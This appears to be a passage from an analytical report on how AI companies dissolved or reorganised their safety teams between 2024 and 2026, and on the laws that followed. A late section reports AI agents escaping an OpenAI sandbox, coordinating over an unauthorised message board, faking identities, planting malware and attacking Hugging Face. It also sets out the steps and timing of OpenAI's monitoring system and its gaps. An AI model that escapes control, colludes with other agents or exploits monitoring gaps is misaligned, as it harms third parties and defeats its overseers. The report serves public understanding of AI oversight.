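In a letter dated 1 July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that some agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees give up the rewards that the law offers whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate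 the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August. A week later, Warren and Trahan asked for copies of the revised documents and a chart showing who at OpenAI could veto a release. They also asked for every instance in which a product had bypassed safety review, citing Microsoft's admission that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

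OpenAI told the senators that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms in the agreements and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in March. Press coverage had already forced most of these concessions in May, before the legislators wrote. The senators did not ask OpenAI to bring Superalignment back in any of their twelve questions. Public attention made it easier for employees to speak about safety, but it did not lead OpenAI to restore the team.

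### The Seoul commitments

Governments were meanwhile asking AI companies to publish safety frameworks. On 21 May 2024, four days after the closure became public, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

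The signatories also agreed to assign roles and enough resources to this work, but they could organise it as they liked. OpenAI could sign easily because its Preparedness team already had such a framework. Superalignment's research did little to help meet the commitments. The commitments therefore gave companies a reason to keep people who test models and write thresholds, but hardly any reason to keep a team working on problems that were years away.

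### A safety committee on OpenAI's board

On 28 May, eleven days after Superalignment ended, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee, and its three other directors included Altman. Five senior employees also sat on it, including Schulman and Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had begun training its next frontier model.

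*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) presented OpenAI's new safety committee as a replacement for Superalignment. The committee had little in common with that team, which did research, because its job was to advise the board on decisions about the company's projects. Its timing suggests that it was a response to criticism. It was a weak response because Altman was a member and would be helping to judge his own management.

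OpenAI fixed that defect in September, when Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board in August, became chair of the committee. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would, with the full board, oversee model launches and have authority to delay one until safety concerns were addressed. Neither Superalignment nor Preparedness had held that authority.

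The new authority belonged to four part-time directors, who depended on company leaders and safety staff to tell them what the tests had found. They could act only if the staff had time to test properly. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) cited people familiar with the matter who said that staff had just nine days for safety testing before the release of GPT-4o. One former employee called the safety work "rushed and not very solid". OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. The committee reviewed the safety results for o1, a model released in September, but OpenAI did not announce that year that the committee had delayed any launch.

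### Preparedness changes hands

In July OpenAI moved Mądry to research on reasoning. The Information broke the news and reported that the company described the job as a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who had seen the internal announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than his old one. Altman called Mądry's new project very important and said Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over Preparedness in the meantime, according to The Star's *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). Quiñonero Candela had earlier run Meta's Responsible AI team.

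NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that the July move came less than a week before the senators' letter, so it cannot have been a response to the letter. Mądry was also serving on OpenAI's 90-day safety review, which was still under way. The timing suggests that bad publicity had not made OpenAI cautious about disturbing its safety teams.

Preparedness continued without its founder, but OpenAI closed Superalignment after its leaders left. One likely reason is that Preparedness ran tests that OpenAI's own rules required for every major release, so the work had to continue whoever was in charge. Superalignment had a distant goal and no recurring task that the rest of the company was waiting for.

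### How many long-term safety researchers left

In August Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people there had been working on the long-term risks of AGI and that nearly half had left, leaving about 16. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

The figures are Kokotajlo's own estimate. He still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI, but he had left four months earlier and gave no list of the 30. Goldman named ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, and Kokotajlo himself is an eleventh. His figures imply fourteen departures, so the size of the loss is plausible. The starting figure of 30 is harder to accept, because Superalignment alone still had about 25 members when it closed, after several departures, and AGI Readiness and other groups also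 employed people concerned with long-term risk. Perhaps he counted only people whose main work was AGI safety as he understood it. If the starting figure were 50, fourteen departures would be a loss of 28 percent.

The estimate also changed as others repeated it. By October Meyer was writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, a group that would include everyone who worked on the safety of current products. Kokotajlo had not said that, and Goldman noted that OpenAI had other people working on product safety. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

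Kokotajlo thought that many had left because they believed, as he did, that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI risks and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI did not publish its own headcount.

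### AGI Readiness

OpenAI's second closure of the year, that of its AGI Readiness team, was quieter. The team advised executives and the board on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared to handle increasingly capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, had been at OpenAI for over six years, and one of his earlier teams had started the company's programme of red teaming by outside experts. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he would leave that Friday and that OpenAI was splitting up his team.

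In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and said he could not rank them. He wanted time for other topics, and so many people at OpenAI reviewed its publications that he could not publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable at a company, and had helped write OpenAI's, but "the constraints have become too much". He wanted to be, and to appear, less biased when advising governments. He had also told the executives and the board most of what he thought they needed to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial.

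Meyer suspected a further reason for Brundage's departure. Brundage's job had once covered safety testing and current policy, but OpenAI had hired senior people from government and politics who took over parts of it. By 2024 he dealt only with AGI, and the company had just moved his economic research group under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Meyer suggested that losing the group might have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage did not confirm this, and his post was friendly towards OpenAI, which had offered to fund his later work. But the explanation fits a common pattern in growing companies and, if correct, means the team was shrinking before its leader left.

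OpenAI distributed the remaining staff among other teams, and Brundage helped transfer some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment. Musk's lawyers later called Rosie Campbell, a member of AGI Readiness, as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She testified that the company had let members look for other jobs inside it, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account shows how embedding staff in other teams can keep them employed and still end their work. The jury sided with Altman (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), but nothing in the verdict contradicts her account of the team.

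The closure came five months after Superalignment's closure had damaged OpenAI's reputation and less than three months after the letters from Congress, so executives had plenty of warning that another one would look bad. They may have judged the risk small because Brundage was leaving on good terms. Altman had commented on a draft of Brundage's post.

### Google's Responsible Innovation team

Google had broken up a safety team of its own, Responsible Innovation, in January 2024. Jen Gennai founded the team in 2018 to apply the company's AI Principles, which she had helped to write. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team's experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice worked with engineers on the likely effects of products.

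In 2022 the team moved into the compliance office, part of the global affairs division that Kent Walker ran. Its workload had grown since 2018, when Google counted about 100 reviews. Wired, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, reported that the small team carried out more than 500 reviews in a year, or about two every working day. Product teams were therefore using the process, but at that pace many of the reviews must have been brief. The team's advice was also not binding in practice. In 2023 Gennai overruled its reviewers' objection to launching the chatbot Bard.

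Gennai and another influential member, Sara Tangdall, left in January 2024. Google moved about 90 percent of the team to Trust and Safety and left the rest in place, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* places Trust and Safety in global affairs too, so most of the staff stayed in the same division. A spokesperson told Wired that the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

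That same month Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had put responsible AI at the top of the company's priorities for 2024. Employees who spoke to Wired thought the reorganization contradicted that priority. It could also have served it, since a larger group with more testing staff might do the job better. The risk was that people who had reviewed products against a set of principles would now mainly look for abuse and policy violations, which are easier to define. Google did not publish enough about the new arrangement to show whether it improved or weakened the work.

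### Google moves its Responsible AI teams to DeepMind

On 18 April Pichai announced another relocation in *Building for our AI future*, telling employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also said Google was investing more in AI testing at Trust and Safety, and that the changes would make it clearer who was responsible for what.

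Google's product schedule explains this move better than public attention does. Pichai was putting all the teams that built large models into DeepMind at the same time, and if he had left the responsibility researchers in Google Research, they would have been studying another division's models. He said the whole reorganisation was meant to simplify decisions and increase "velocity". Speed can make safety work harder, because safety staff often need a launch delayed, but being close to the models also lets them find problems before a launch date is set. As far as is known, the teams stayed together, unlike Superalignment's members. Google moved safety staff again in 2026.

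Bad publicity may have contributed to Google's move. In February the company had stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, after it depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. An error like that gives a company a commercial reason to have people who understand bias work alongside those who train the model. Pichai did not mention the episode, but he wrote that Google had to be the best at releasing "accurate, trustworthy, and transparent" AI products.

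Pichai ended the memo by warning employees that the company was a business, and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The day before, Google had fired 28 employees over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. By then Google had split up the team it created after the 2018 protest over Project Maven, and it was much less willing to tolerate such protests.

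## January 2025 to June 2026: new safety laws and another closure at OpenAI

### From "safety" to "security"

Political leaders and technology executives met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, which followed summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The British hosts had called the first one a safety summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, said in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

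Later that week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not address bias or freedom of speech. In March Wired reported that the American AI Safety Institute had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its research partners. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

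Both institutes survived under new names and kept testing models for cyber and biological risks. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, this was mostly maintenance. The two governments dropped the work that resembled a responsible-AI team's. A company that followed their lead in 2025 had less reason to employ people who worked on bias, but about as much reason as before to employ people who tested for biological or cyber risks.

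### What the new laws require of a company

Lawmakers were still responding to the surge in public attention of 2023. The European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in July 2025 it published a code of practice explaining how makers of general-purpose models could comply. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before.

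New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that became law on 27 March 2026. Eight days before she signed it, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

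The two state laws share most of their wording. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

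| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Underlying duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| Framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | The same, with more detail | Send it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
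| Responsibility for risk | "Internal governance practices" | The same, plus three named contacts | Assigned roles at several levels, with adequate resources |
| Dedicated safety team | Not required | Not required | Not required |

#### California

A large developer's framework must describe how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, reduces the risks it finds and uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets the company set the thresholds and decide who does this work.

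With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

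SB 53 does not give anyone inside the company authority over launches. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy", but the reviewer may be the executive who wants to release the model. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment with them. It called the law "foundational but limited" and questioned whether a disclosure law is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

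The law does recognise safety staff in one way. Its whistleblower protections, noted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees have more legal security than the people who left OpenAI in early 2024 under threat of losing their shares. But the protection depends on the job, so an employee whose company closes her safety team and moves her to ordinary product work might lose it for anything she learns afterwards.

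#### New York

The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to apply the law, and large developers pay its costs. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. The $1 million maximum is 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer.

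An earlier version of the bill came closer to regulating how a company organises its safety work. It required the safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the New York State Senate. The amended list of what a framework must contain omits this requirement. Instead, a large developer must file a statement every two years naming three contacts. The first answers inquiries from officials, and could be a lawyer with no involvement in safety testing.

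#### The European Union

The EU code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show some other way of complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

This chapter is the most detailed of the three texts on who is responsible. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk (for example, to a board committee), owning it (to managers such as the head of research), supporting and monitoring that work (perhaps to a chief risk officer), and independently checking that it is adequate (as an internal auditor would). They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Superalignment's researchers had no such rule to cite when OpenAI's leaders routinely refused their requests for compute. But the code covers managing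 risks from particular models, so it might not have helped a team that studied systems nobody had built yet.

#### Tasks without teams

A company could dissolve its only safety team and still comply with all three texts, provided that other people did the required work. If it broke up the group that tests its chatbot, SB 53 would still require it to run the tests described in its framework and publish a summary of the results for each new model. If running fewer tests materially changed the framework, the company would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would therefore be more likely to notice if the work stopped than they were in 2024, when Google declined to say what had happened to Responsible Innovation's reviews.

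The same rule gives companies a reason to leave team names out of their frameworks. If a framework names the team that runs the tests, closing that team may count as a material change that the company must explain publicly. A framework that refers only to "qualified staff" does not need to change after a reorganisation.

The laws are likely to favour some safety staff over others. They create recurring work for people who run evaluations, write reports and handle incidents, mostly in the fields that Preparedness already covered. They create much less work for researchers on long-term alignment. The two state laws create almost none for responsible-AI teams, because they focus on catastrophes, such as the deaths of 50 people, rather than on harms such as biased hiring. Their threshold is also based on computing operations, not on a model's ability. A company that learned to train equally capable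 models with less computing could therefore fall outside both state laws, although California's Department of Technology must advise every year from 2027 on whether to update the definition.

### OpenAI's Mission Alignment team

On 11 February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed another team and moved its seven employees to other teams "in recent weeks". The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

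Sam Altman had announced the team on 25 September 2024, in a message to staff about the departures of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two research leaders. He wrote that Achiam would work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right" for OpenAI to succeed at its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The next month the team took over some projects from AGI Readiness, which OpenAI was then splitting up.

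Accounts of the team's work differ. According to the AI newsletter Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team "a support function" that explained the company's mission and the effects of AI to staff and the public. The newsletter itself described a broader role, which included keeping the company's internal operations consistent with the mission. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, connected the team's purpose to the company's AI models.

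*OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a Chinese report by 吕 (2026) for the business news outlet Yicai, makes the largest claim, which is that Achiam lost a right to review new products before launch in the change of job. If so, the team's head had some authority over launches. This is hard to reconcile with a "support function" of seven people, and OpenAI had given its board's safety committee the power to delay a launch in the month it founded the team. After closing the team, OpenAI had an interest in making it sound minor, but Altman's original announcement did not mention product reviews either.

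#### Whether it succeeded Superalignment

Mission Alignment did very different work from Superalignment, although some reports presented it as that team's successor, probably because both names contain "alignment". Superalignment's 25 or so members did technical research on controlling superintelligence, which needed a great deal of compute. Mission Alignment had six or seven people, who worked on keeping the company aligned with its stated purpose. Their work involved explaining the mission to staff and needed hardly any compute.

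OpenAI's Alignment team continued the kind of work Superalignment had done. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, a job advertisement online in June 2026, describes the team's task as making sure that increasingly capable systems "reliably follow human intent" and remain controllable. The advertisement is weak evidence of the team's size or influence, but it shows that OpenAI had not given up alignment research when it closed Mission Alignment. The person hired would take on priorities that "don't otherwise have an owner", so some safety work at OpenAI evidently had nobody in charge of it.

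Mission Alignment was closer to AGI Readiness, which had also dealt with the company's relation to the wider world, than to Superalignment. Its closure meant the loss of a small advisory team, and equating it with the closure of Superalignment would greatly overstate how much technical research OpenAI lost.

#### Why it closed, and what its leader did next

OpenAI said the change was part of a routine reorganisation and that members would do similar work in their new roles, but it did not say what those roles were. The closure therefore counts as a dissolution with some embedding, like the two in 2024.

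The team's opening and closing dates fit OpenAI's corporate restructuring better than they fit a fall in public attention, because the team had never received much. On the day in September 2024 when Altman announced the team, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to remove its business from the control of its non-profit board. That plan raised doubts among staff and the public about the mission. OpenAI completed a modified restructuring in October 2025, leaving the non-profit in formal control, and closed the team about three months later. A team that explained the mission would have been most useful while the restructuring was under way. However, OpenAI has not given the restructuring as a reason for the closure, and the matching dates do not prove a connection.

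In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam said he would study "how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He had one named colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet. Their early subjects included how AI affects international security, and how markets and governments are affected when an AI system gets better results by thinking for longer. Achiam had joined OpenAI as a safety researcher more than eight years earlier. His new work might help policymakers, but nothing in his description of it involved checking OpenAI's own conduct.

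The job lasted about five months. According to 吕, he announced in early July that he would leave at the end of the month, saying there was no specific reason and he could now pursue the mission from outside a frontier lab. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him among several people who left the company's safety and alignment work that summer.

### A new head of Preparedness

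OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders several times after Aleksander Mądry moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Safety remained a related part of his new job, according to Fortune (2025). In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of Preparedness, with base pay of up to $555,000. In his appeal for applicants, Altman mentioned the safety of "running systems that can self-improve".

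On 3 February 2026, eight days before the news about Mission Alignment, Altman announced that the job had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). Altman called him "by far the best candidate". The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Scandinaro's warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and adds that Altman planned to work with him on changes across the company.

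The advertisement appeared days before SB 53 took effect, and the law gave OpenAI a reason to put somebody senior in charge of thresholds and tests. Its models were probably a stronger reason. OpenAI had recently rated a new coding model "high" for cyber risk, the level at which its own framework requires extra safeguards. An experienced head of testing helps such a company release products, which fits the view that safety teams are part of product development.

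The salary drew a lot of press coverage, and hiring from a rival with a reputation for caution was good publicity, but neither shows how much power the new head had. Under the framework, the company's leaders still decided on releases, and six months later journalists and OpenAI were disputing whether the Preparedness team still existed.

### xAI and the Grok scandal

Elon Musk's company xAI had made most of the same formal promises as its rivals. It signed the Seoul commitments, but in February 2025 it published only a draft framework. It missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August. By then it had also signed the safety chapter of the EU code.

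In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, would edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

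CNN reported that three members of xAI's already small safety team, including the head of product safety, had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal. One source told the network that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. In February, an anonymous former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. This is one person's view, but it is consistent with CNN's report that safety staff were leaving before the harm became public.

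xAI did not announce a new safety team in response. Public attention was intense and concerned a harm that anyone could understand, so if attention alone were enough to make a company found a team, xAI should have founded one. Regulators, however, wanted the pictures to stop, and a filter was a faster answer than a team. Musk had also shown at Twitter that condemnation from outside would not make him rebuild an ethics group. And SB 53 was no help, because sexualised pictures of real people do not meet its definition of a critical safety incident, however many of them a model produces.

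### DeepMind staff and military contracts

At Google DeepMind, the pressure for a new safety body came from employees. In May 2024, nearly 200 of them signed a letter, later published by Time, asking the laboratory to end military customers' access to its technology and to set up a governance body to keep them from regaining it. In 2025, after Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, about 300 of DeepMind's London staff sought to join a trade union.

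The campaign grew in 2026. Hundreds of Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, signed letters asking the company not to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and others asked it to stop working with the US immigration authorities. Google still signed its contract with the Pentagon. The 2018 protest over Project Maven had led Google to let that project's contract expire, publish a written policy and set up a team to apply it, but the 2026 campaign had won no similar concessions by June.

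The staff had less leverage in 2026 than in 2018. Google had become more willing to dismiss protesters, and engineers who objected to defence work had fewer large laboratories to move to because Google's rivals were competing for the same work. Managers also no longer had a published list of forbidden uses to defend. Google had removed the rule that employees first asked for in 2018, and they were now asking the company to restore it.

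## July to December 2026: model escapes, reorganisations and outside assessors

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Its Preparedness team was meant to anticipate such events, and the news brought renewed attention to catastrophic risk. By early September, though, OpenAI had divided Preparedness's work among separate leaders, and Google had moved about 90 safety staff out of its AI laboratory. Over the autumn OpenAI added rules for pausing and reviewing its models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

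| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI puts its safety teams under a research executive, and its head of safety systems leaves |
| July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands Preparedness, according to the Financial Times |
| 5 August | Google announces a new leader for Google DeepMind |
| 18 August | OpenAI denies disbanding Preparedness and announces a two-week pause in training |
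| Early September | Google moves its AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs |
| 12 September | Sam Altman promises outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces access for six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces four embedded assessors |
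| 18 November | OpenAI describes its new safety reviews |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the technical report on the escape that OpenAI published in late August. OpenAI had been testing its models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. About 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) could not complete a task OpenAI had assigned them. They built a message board to exchange information, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents. Some found a way out of the sandbox and posted it on the board. A group of 700 then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and software that much of the AI industry uses.

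No human had directed the attack. TNW reported that the models had also faked identities and planted malware on a widely used software repository, and that the breakout had gone on for months before anyone caught it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta reported similar behaviour in their own models.

House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand answers, and a British regulator said it was monitoring the problem. On 15 September the House science committee met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and METR, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

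OpenAI had drawn some of this attention itself by disclosing the attack. TNW argued that a company that did not care how its safety record looked would have had easier options.

### OpenAI puts its safety teams under research

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July after two years in the job. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021. He oversaw alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and systems that score a model's answers against written rules during training. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head.

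The reorganisation probably came before the news about Hugging Face. TNW's account listed the outside pressures on OpenAI that month, including an investigation by 42 state attorneys general, but did not mention the attack. If the reorganisation did come first, public alarm about the attack did not cause it, although executives may already have known about the escape.

Chen wrote that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay a product, than one that reports separately. For example, if a test goes badly a week before a launch, a research executive who oversees safety and also has to get the model finished may settle the matter before it reaches the chief executive. With a separate safety executive, the chief executive would hear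 a senior person argue each side.

The merger did not change anyone's formal powers. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders could still accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Chen and the critics were arguing about informal influence, which outsiders can hardly observe.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) was among the articles that repeated the claim. OpenAI denied it on 18 August. TNW had published its own article without asking OpenAI for comment. It added the denial and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

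The two sides agree on most of what happened. In its denial, OpenAI listed separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The company's president, Greg Brockman, defended a restructuring that he said would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at the company but moved to work on self-improving AI.

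They disagree about whether these people still make up a team. OpenAI's statement named no head of Preparedness, and the last person to hold the job now has a narrower one, which supports the Financial Times's account. But several leaders who apply the same framework and report to the same person could reasonably count as a team. Whether somebody still puts their results together matters more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined skill at breaking into computers with unauthorised coordination, and a specialist in only one of these might have underestimated the danger. Jain can see both, but she also has to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

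The strongest criticism came from people with some stake. Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment before he left for Anthropic, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, much as he had said in 2024. An unnamed source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not concentrating enough. Other staff complained of burnout from repeated reshuffles, which does not imply that the tests had become worse.

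OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach about $1 trillion, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company had already closed its video app, Sora. These plans explain the timing better than public attention does. OpenAI split up Preparedness's work while attention was rising, whereas the simplest version of the view that safety teams are for show predicts that it would have waited until attention fell. OpenAI may, however, have planned the change before the disclosure and decided not to postpone it.

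Reports also disagree about how many safety teams OpenAI has closed. In July TNW listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. A month later it called Preparedness the third, counting only Superalignment and AGI Readiness before it. CTech named AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as Preparedness's predecessors and left out Superalignment, although OpenAI founded Mission Alignment almost a year after Preparedness. The lists name four teams in total, or three if OpenAI's denial is correct. Neither number is a good measure of how much safety work stopped, because the teams differed so much in size and purpose.

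Preparedness's testing continued. In November OpenAI rated its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol critical for cybersecurity and high for biological and chemical risks, according to a headline summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The rules that had helped Preparedness outlast its first leader evidently did not require a separate team to run the tests.

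### Pauses, monitors and safety cases

In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the decision to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for cyber risk. OpenAI had written that threshold for its Preparedness team to apply. The company has not said who made the decision, so it is unclear whether the team's former members were responsible.

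OpenAI announced at the same time that it had paused some training for two weeks. Many other jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work first in line, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company also extended its monitoring of models, which works in four steps:

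1. Small programs called classifiers check a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or part of a word.
2. If a classifier finds something suspicious, an automated investigator examines the model's actions and whatever reasoning it has written down. It looks for signs such as data theft or attempts to get round safeguards.
3. The system aims to alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes.
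4. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test.

A model could therefore misbehave for about an hour before anyone had to stop it. The second step also depends partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing. When Fortune asked Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, about this problem, he said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

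Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The computing used for monitoring therefore grows with development, unlike the fixed amount OpenAI pledged to Superalignment.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. In 2025 OpenAI had replaced the ban on improving a critical model with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the model's risks during development, which leaves more room for judgement. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. Axios observed that neither company was stopping, and that the frontier labs had settled on the milder word "pacing".

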